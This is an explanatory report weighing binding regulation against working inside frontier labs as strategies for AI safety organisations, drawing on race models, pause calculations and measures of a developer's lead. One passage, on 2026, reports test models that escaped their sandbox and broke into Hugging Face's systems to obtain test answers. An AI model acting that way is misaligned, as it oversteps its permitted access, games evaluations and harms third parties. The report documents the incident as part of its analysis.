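# Should AI safety organisations pursue binding regulation or work inside frontier labs?

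## What safety organisations can do from outside and inside AI companies

Organisations that want to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can try to persuade governments to adopt and enforce rules, or they can try to change what the companies building the most capable models do by working with them as outside testers or employees. Money and staff used for one approach are not available for the other. The two approaches can also interfere with each other, since a group that pickets a company's offices will probably not get early access to its models.

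People who agree about the dangers of AI still disagree about what to do. *AISN #85*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, described a clash among safety advocates (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Some want to convince developers to stop advancing capabilities, while others want to make sure the developers they consider most responsible are in the lead.

### Developers, safety organisations and binding rules

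A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An AI safety organisation is a body outside these companies that works mainly to reduce serious harm from advanced AI, through research, evaluation, advocacy or funding. By this definition, Anthropic is not a safety organisation, however much it spends on safety. The harms include people losing control of AI systems and criminals using them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This sense of "AI safety" is fairly recent. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* pointed out that the phrase once referred to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

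A rule is binding when a public authority can enforce it with a penalty, an order or a refusal of permission. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a developer that no authority can enforce as such. The distinction depends on enforcement, whatever the signatories call the document. President Trump described a safety accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 as "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

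Many developers have a safety framework, their own written policy on which model capabilities trigger which precautions. These policies are voluntary, but a law could oblige companies to publish them or keep to them. Around the time of the 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic welcomed the safety plans that more than 16 companies had promised to follow, and argued that governments should enforce the transparency of those plans.

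### The range of options

Campaign groups work furthest from the companies. PauseAI, which wants governments to pause frontier development, has built a presence in more than 15 countries on a total of $600,000 since 2023. Humans in Control, a US group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, wants to make AI safeguards a real issue in the 2028 election, and its long-term aim is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. These groups think politicians will not act without voters behind them. PauseAI describes a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its case but could not act on it without public support. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly argues that most Americans, Europeans and Australians already believe AI development is going too fast to be safe, but do not yet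 rank it among the issues they care about most. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, considers this kind of work badly underfunded compared with the rest of the field. As the founder of a campaign group, Gates has an interest in this claim, but PauseAI's small budget makes it plausible.

Other groups help write legislation. In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and get it through the legislature. The youth-led advocacy group Encode and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

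Election spending is newer, and in the US it runs mostly through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. Public First, a network with significant backing from Anthropic, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Its main opponent is Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Their largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First spent about $15 million there supporting Alex Bores, co-author of a state AI safety law, and that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

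Safety organisations can also sue under existing laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a law firm have brought a class action against OpenAI over the events of July 2026 described below. According to Duball, the plaintiffs rely on a Californian computer-fraud statute and argue that the company cannot defend itself by saying that its AI acted autonomously.

Independent research doesn't need an AI company's permission, though it often goes better with access to a company's models. Redwood Research works on ways to keep AI systems under control even if they turn out to be untrustworthy. The older Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its history on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match human values. Its president, Nate Soares, told Kaste that he had spent perhaps ten years on research (*As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence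 apocalypse is nigh*). MIRI has since moved from research mostly to arguing for an international halt.

Outside organisations can work more closely with developers by evaluating their models. Apollo Research, for example, tests models for deceptive behaviour under agreements with the companies that make them. Some evaluators charge for this work, while others receive only access to the models. An embedded evaluator works more closely still, with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and records. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to this arrangement in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) names METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, as the kind of organisation that might fill the role, and compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees.

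Safety organisations can also help people get jobs inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours has long advertised safety jobs at frontier developers, and MATS, a research training programme, has trained many of the people who fill them. The most ambitious option is to found a developer, and Anthropic is the standard example.

In practice, the two ends of the range share donors. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that advocates AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the largest donors to Leading the Future. An organisation that presses for binding rules may therefore be allied with one frontier developer against the leadership of another, and it has to expect questions about whose interests it serves.

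### How the field got here

People with safety concerns have been inside the frontier developers from the start. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and took the possibility of disaster seriously. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both warned publicly about superhuman AI before they helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Amodei now says they reasoned that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. They hoped to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, and so start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy good safety practice.

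*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is the best-known attempt to stop the race from outside. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter in March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". During it, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. If the labs did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium, so the letter combined a voluntary strategy with a binding one as the fallback.

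The open letter calling for a pause gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but no lab paused. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) reported that Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had signed, but the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. Some people suspected that Musk, who was about to start an AI company, wanted time to catch up. Six months after the letter, its organiser, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

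Amodei makes a different objection, that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. Models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers would have had little to study with the extra time. Amodei compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is a serious point about research, but it doesn't apply to the other half of the letter, which asked for regulators, audits and liability rules. Legislatures are slow and could have used the extra time however weak the models were.

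The demand still grew. PauseAI started in 2023, and in September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which went well beyond a six-month pause. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed. The coalition has also widened. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include PauseAI and ControlAI, a group that lobbies legislators directly, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign fronted by popular video creators, is collecting signatures for a global slowdown by international agreement. The Center for AI Safety will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

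### Why the choice became pressing in 2026

In 2026 AI began to speed up AI research, which shortened the time available to safety organisations. Amodei claimed in a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI models already wrote most of the code at major AI companies. By September he was writing that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. If it continues, a law that takes three years to pass will govern models far beyond the ones its drafters had in mind, and an evaluator who needs two months per model will also fall behind.

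The other development was a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked external computer systems during tests. The most serious involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, so it had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The test environment gave them no direct access to the internet, but they escaped it, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its production systems to get them. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with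 public models. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. It later withdrew the prototype from research use and asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

People disagree about how much to conclude from this incident. The damage was small, the models were running without their normal safeguards, and OpenAI thinks they were "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. Amodei replies that a group of more capable agents with the same disregard for limits could cause catastrophic damage, and he worries that within 6–12 months such a group could take over computers across the whole internet. That forecast is one person's judgement, but the incident does show that a model can do serious harm before its developer releases it. Rules and evaluations that begin at release would have missed the incident.

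### The danger of being overtaken

Suppose a careful developer spends six extra months testing before it trains its next model, and a less careful rival is three months behind. The rival reaches the next level of capability first, so the extra testing makes one company's model safer but puts a less careful company in the lead. This problem, called overtaking, is the central difficulty for both strategies. A safety organisation that persuades the most careful developer to slow down may do harm if nobody else slows. A national law may also do harm if the strongest rivals are abroad.

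The argument's weakness is that every developer can use it. Each can describe itself as the careful one and its rivals as the threat, and then all of them speed up. Whether overtaking is a real danger depends mainly on how far behind the rivals are and whether they would slow down too. Even Amodei, who has more reason than most to believe in changing the industry by example, now wants governments to require other developers to accept embedded evaluators and to support industry-wide limits on the pace of progress.

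Some people oppose AI safety work altogether. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to US AI politics, summarises the view behind Leading the Future as being that AI means abundance, and that regulation entrenches the incumbents and helps China. If that is right, safety organisations do harm when they succeed. Others accept the risks but distrust the companies that warn of them, and suspect those companies of shaping the rules to suit themselves, which is known as regulatory capture.

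Because a careful developer that slows down may be overtaken, a director or funder who takes the risks seriously first needs to know when slowing down would leave that developer worse off, and how long a rival would need to reach its current capability. The next question is what a safety organisation can get from the companies through staff inside them, evaluation contracts and promises. After that come the legal questions of what a domestic statute would have to require, how campaigns for one succeed or fail, and what international rules would add. Those answers are needed before asking whether anyone should pause or resign without waiting for others, and how to divide a budget between the two strategies.

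## When slowing down makes a careful developer worse off

Precautions take time and computing power, so a developer that takes more of them usually moves more slowly. Researchers have built mathematical models of several rivals facing that trade-off. The models are crude, but they help show which facts about the rivals matter.

### Why rivals cut back on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a mediocre team can win by taking fewer precautions when μ is small.

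A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI first, where e is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity doesn't depend on how careful the rival is. The teams in this model cut their precautions because they want to be the winner, whereas a developer may say it has to hurry because its rivals are reckless.

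Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and all n teams have chosen the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds an ε chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

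When all capabilities are public, by contrast, the most capable team always wins, but it has to stop the runner-up from winning by accepting less safety. A runner-up that is behind by Δ can win only if its safety level is more than Δ below the leader's. The leader therefore cuts its own safety until the runner-up would rather lose than go that low, which happens at s = Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.2 keeps a safety level of 20%.

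The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1.5:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Lower enmity always helps, and extra teams usually hurt. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between groups and encouraging them to merge.

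The result about information is awkward for safety organisations, many of which measure what models can do and publish their findings. But the teams in this model choose only once and can't make a deal. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that race over time and whose newest capabilities stay hidden for a while. According to the economist Gan's summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), one of its results is that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. So publishing how close the rivals are may well do harm when no agreement is possible, but it is probably necessary for an agreement to last.

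### When regulation helps, and when it does harm

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked which of three strategies would spread if developers copied whoever was doing best. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and conditionally safe developers start with precautions and then copy their opponent's previous move.

A developer can earn a small payment each round and a large prize at the end. Skipping precautions makes it s times as fast (s now stands for speed) and saves it a cost each round, but creates a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. In any round, a regulator may detect the unsafe work, and the developer then earns nothing for that round.

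When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the payments along the way. If everyone is unsafe, prizes arrive s times as fast, but developers keep them only with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for the group when p is above 1 − 1/s. It may still not spread, because two developers of the same kind share the prize, while an unsafe developer takes all of it from a safe one. If both kinds of opponent are equally common, a developer does better by being safe only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

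If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, regulation helps because developers end up working unsafely even though they would all do better with precautions. Above 78%, regulation is unnecessary because the danger is enough to make developers take precautions. Below 33%, unsafe work is better for the group, and regulation only delays the benefits. In a very long race, developers can be more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues would then encourage risk-taking.

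The 33% figure shouldn't reassure anyone about catastrophes, because the model measures only the developers' welfare. Han and colleagues found the same thresholds when a disaster also hits the other developers in the race, but that still leaves out the general public. People who share the danger and get little of the prize would want precautions at a much lower risk. The finding that regulation can do harm is more convincing for ordinary product failures than for catastrophes.

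The chance of detection doesn't appear in either short-race threshold. Being caught costs a developer one round's income, which is trivial compared with the prize. A law that fines a frontier developer a small part of its revenue would have the same weakness.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) changes the original model, in which every developer competes with every other. In the new version, a few developers have a great many competitors and most have few, and unsafe work becomes less common even without regulation. When the researchers made the best-connected developers always work safely, many of the others did too. In long races, one such developer out of 1,000 was usually enough to have this effect. But these developers can also hold back useful risk-taking when the danger is low.

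This result probably doesn't transfer well to frontier developers, so it offers less support than it seems to for concentrating on one or two influential companies. The handful of frontier developers all compete with one another, which is much closer to the original model, and the committed developers had a much smaller effect in evenly connected populations.

So far, the regulator has been only a probability of getting caught. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) gives regulators interests of their own, as a private audit firm would have. In the model, a developer complies when the penalty, multiplied by the share of users who trust AI and the share of regulators who do their job, exceeds the cost of safety. But a regulator that does its job pays for monitoring and gets the same funding as one that doesn't, so it always does better by cutting corners, however harsh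 the penalty for developers.

Alalawi and colleagues found two solutions. A government can reward regulators for catching violations, which works if the AI isn't too risky for its users. Alternatively, users can see each regulator's record and refuse products approved by a bad one, which ties the regulator's funding to its reputation. This works if enforcement is cheap enough, but it helps less against catastrophes, which also hit people who never used the product. A group campaigning for a law should therefore ask who pays the inspectors and what happens to them if they miss something.

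### Evidence on competitive pressure

There is some experimental evidence that people respond to competition as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who each played a company racing against one rival. A safe move took a player forward one step, and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but they added to the risk that a winner would lose everything. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

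The researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance, failed. People chose unsafe moves about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had made one in the previous round. For a player who was level and had just played safe, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose unsafe moves more often. The researchers found these patterns only after the original predictions had failed, and warn against reading them as cause and effect. The players were also risking only their own winnings in a short online game. The experiment is weak evidence about company boards, though it fits the idea that one developer's recklessness can spread.

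In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used a Delphi survey, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with the two other highest-rated risks. On average, the experts who rated it gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. The estimate fell to 7% with "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures, a bigger proportional fall than for dangerous capabilities or for weapons and cyberattacks.

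A catastrophe in this survey meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the financial threshold is much easier to reach. Saeri and colleagues also left the countermeasures vague on purpose, so different experts may have had different policies in mind. The fall to 7% suggests that experts think race pressure can be reduced, but a funder can't tell from it whether they were imagining laws or voluntary promises.

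### A break-even rule

None of this tells a careful leader whether to pause. A simple calculation can at least show what the answer depends on. Let r0 be the risk of catastrophe if the leader carries on, r1 the risk if it pauses and keeps its lead, and ru the risk if a rival overtakes. Let q be the probability that a rival overtakes because of the pause. The total risk after pausing is

(1 − q) × r1 + q × ru

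A pause reduces risk if this is lower than r0. When ru is higher than r1, that means

q < (r0 − r1) / (ru − r1)

The numerator is what the pause gains if nobody overtakes the developer, and the denominator is how much worse things get if somebody does. The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Carry on (r0) | Pause and keep the lead (r1) | Rival overtakes (ru) | Pause if q is below |
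|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 20% | 18% | 30% | 17% |

In the top row, the pause is worthwhile unless the rival is more likely than not to overtake the leader. In the second row, the rival is much more dangerous, so the leader can accept at most a 20% chance of being overtaken. In the third row, the rival is no more dangerous than the leader was at full speed, so the leader loses nothing by pausing. In the last row, the pause achieves little even when it goes well.

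Both q and r1 depend on how long the pause lasts. If a developer has a six-month lead, a two-month pause hardly raises q. A longer pause may reduce r1 further, but it gives the rival time to catch up. The size of the lead is therefore the obvious thing to measure.

Estimating ru is harder because it requires judging whether the rival is really less careful. The developer making the decision is a poor judge, since any developer can call its rivals reckless. If it is ahead, it may also favour a joint slowdown, which would preserve its position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slower pace while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A safety organisation without independent evidence that the rival is less careful should probably start with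 ru close to r0, which makes pausing look much better than the companies usually suggest.

A law that binds the rivals can make pausing less risky. If the leader in the top row faces a 60% chance of being overtaken, pausing alone gives a risk of 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%, slightly worse than carrying on. If a law makes the rivals slow down and take more precautions, so that q and ru both fall to 20%, the same pause gives a risk of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%. These numbers are also invented, and a national law would leave foreign rivals free to overtake.

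Limits on speed mainly lower q, and safety requirements mainly lower ru. Gan found that the difference can be large in a model where three equally careful labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on research, and AI takes over more of that research as it improves. Racing labs get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outclasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule binding all three, set to maximise their joint profits, would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If the law instead makes every lab raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, without limiting speed, the labs race harder and the chance falls only to 54%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but sets no speed limit, won't slow the race.

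The starting figures of 18 months and 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the outputs aren't predictions, and the reasoning behind them is more useful. Each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, while that speed improves its own chance of the prize. It will accept another month's delay only if the month removes 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require.

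In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but it still lowers total risk. We would expect this from the break-even rule when rivals are no more dangerous than the leader.

### What the extra time buys

A pause is worth nothing if r1 equals r0. Amodei in effect made this objection to a pause in 2023, when researchers could learn too little from the models. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The extra time would also let outside evaluators check the work and let the public debate how to use AI.

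Others at frontier labs also want more time. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki didn't think any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident.

How much an extra year helps depends on how safety research progresses. Gan assumes that knowledge builds up steadily with time, and that a year of learning removes about 64% of the danger at every later level of capability. Under these assumptions, a common rule that may delay the end point by at most 12 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. But Gan chose the rate of learning to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a system of outside risk assessments would cut the risk to about 40%, so the model can't confirm that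 extra time helps this much. If there is no learning, slowing down makes things worse in the model, because the world spends longer with dangerous systems without getting better at controlling them.

Safety researchers learn most from the newest models, so a complete halt might slow their work too. Amodei's version of pacing is meant to avoid this by having developers keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. Computing power also keeps growing during a slowdown, which limits the time gained. In Gan's model, a lab that halves its research share, from 50% to 25% of computing power, takes 22 months instead of 18, so it gives up a lot of speed for four extra months.

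If researchers do learn more from better models, a developer that can slow down for only a few months without losing its lead should do so later, when the models are both more informative and more dangerous. This is a good argument against one company having paused alone in 2023. It's much weaker against a pause by everyone, because no company would have lost its lead.

### What the models leave out

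Most of these models have one winner, or one prize that matters far more than everything else, but real markets often have room for several companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* lets the size of the winner's advantage vary, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to prefer a moratorium. Suppose the runner-up gets 90% of what the winner gets. A race with a 15% chance of losing everything is then a bad bet even for a player who is certain to win it. In Gan's results, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49% if arriving early matters half as much for winning the prize.

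It's often unclear what winning the AI race is supposed to achieve. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the US would lead in, by how much and for how long. Bauschard doubts that a slightly better model brings military dominance, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

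Many models also make the racers identical, which leaves out a careful developer's worry that its rivals are less careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* has two identical players, which it lists as a limitation, and neither can speed up safety research by spending more on it.

Reputation is also mostly missing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. If this is right, a careful leader can lower ru by example, even for a rival that later overtakes it. The evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and he admits in the same essay that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

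The models also leave out much of what governments can do. A government can subsidise its favourite developer, restrict a rival's access to chips or force companies to merge. Any of these could change q more than a developer's own decision to pause would.

Finally, talk of a race can help to cause one. A developer that expects its rivals to continue regardless will see little point in restraint, and its rivals will reason the same way about it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for alignment research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Officials might then tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a similar warning from Alex Zhao, a research scientist at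 OpenAI, who compared the race to the Manhattan Project. A false belief that a rival is close behind can do much of the same damage as a real rival. Anyone who argues against a pause because a rival is close behind should therefore be able to say how far behind it is and how they know.

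## How to measure a developer's lead

A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the capability the developer has now. Nobody can observe this directly, because capability has no natural unit and companies don't show one another their best models. Anyone who wants to know whether a developer can slow down without being overtaken has to estimate its lead from test scores and other indirect evidence.

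### Turning index points into months

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale for comparing models over time. A single benchmark is a poor yardstick, since all weak models score near zero on a hard one and all strong models score near 100% on an easy one. The index gets round this with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It builds on Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

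1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The method estimates all the values together, so it doesn't need a score for every model on every benchmark.

A lead in points on this scale is meaningful mainly in comparison with the usual rate of progress. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and two days later Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that the model had scored 174. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that five-point lead equals about 4.3 months of progress.

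On 17 November, however, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2, ending Anthropic's public lead after about a week.

Both figures are right, but they measure different things. Four months is the size of the improvement over the best model then available, at the average pace. The week is how long it took the nearest rival to release something as good. OpenAI can't have built GPT-6.2 Astra in eight days in response to Fable 5.2, so it was probably almost level with Anthropic when Fable 5.2 came out. For a decision to slow down, the short figure matters much more, because the break-even rule depends on how soon a rival would overtake. A better estimate of the lead is

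(leader's best model − rival's best model) / rival's speed

where "best" includes models that nobody outside the company has used. The rival's speed also matters. If OpenAI had really been five points behind but was improving by 28 points a year, it would have needed only 2.1 months to catch up.

The index is also weak evidence of whether a model can do the particular things that would make it dangerous. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks and that none met its standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index. A developer that leads by a few points on general tests may therefore have no lead in AI research or cyberattacks.

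### How far behind China and open-weight models are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a developer that pauses can't stop people from using one. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. At 14 points a year, a seven-month gap is about eight points, but the pace has changed since that estimate.

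The gap in computing power looks much larger. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

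A developer with a fourteenth of a rival's computing power would need algorithms 14 times as efficient to train an equally good model in the same time. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the developer would be roughly 18 months behind. Chinese models haven't usually been that far behind. One reason is that methods spread between companies through publications, staff who change jobs and sometimes theft. Another is that a frontier model may not need the largest data centre. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

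Computing power may matter more in future. It determines how many experiments a company can run and, if AI takes over more of the research, how many AI systems can work on it at once. Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The 7% figure compares two sites rather than two countries, but it makes it less likely that China will suddenly overtake the US unless someone steals a model or the methods behind it. Amodei argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, a blogger, agrees, though he criticises much else in Amodei's essay.

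### What outsiders can't see

The leading developers have unreleased models. A company may be testing a model, using it only for its own research, or holding it back because it failed a safety test, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. In the last case, the developer's caution makes it look further behind than it is.

Outsiders also can't see how much AI is speeding up a company's research. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data when it estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. OpenAI reports that its AI agents can do some research tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, and it wants governments to develop common ways to measure this progress. Public tests may not provide this information. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*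 that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Better algorithms are even harder to detect. An outsider can photograph a data centre from space and estimate its power supply, but the images don't show whether a developer has found a more efficient way to train models. Kaplan's disclosure about computing power showed that outside experts had wrongly assumed for most of a year that Anthropic was using more computing power, when it was using less and using it more efficiently.

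### OpenAI's proposal to measure pretraining loss

A developer first pretrains a language model by training it to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and actions, to make the model better at tasks such as coding. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it didn't see in training, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale.

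In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use this as a shared measure of progress. He also published OpenAI's own figures, which developers rarely do, and accepted that doing so would show competitors more clearly where the company stands. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes that OpenAI measured the loss on its internal source code. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts them into the geometric average probability that the model gave to the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

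| Model or range | Loss | Probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects more transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

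Loss has an advantage over the index for measuring a lead. Pretraining comes early in development, so a rival's loss would give some warning of models it hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows a big improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to its next internal model. A public leaderboard couldn't have shown that further gap. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the acceleration might partly be an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

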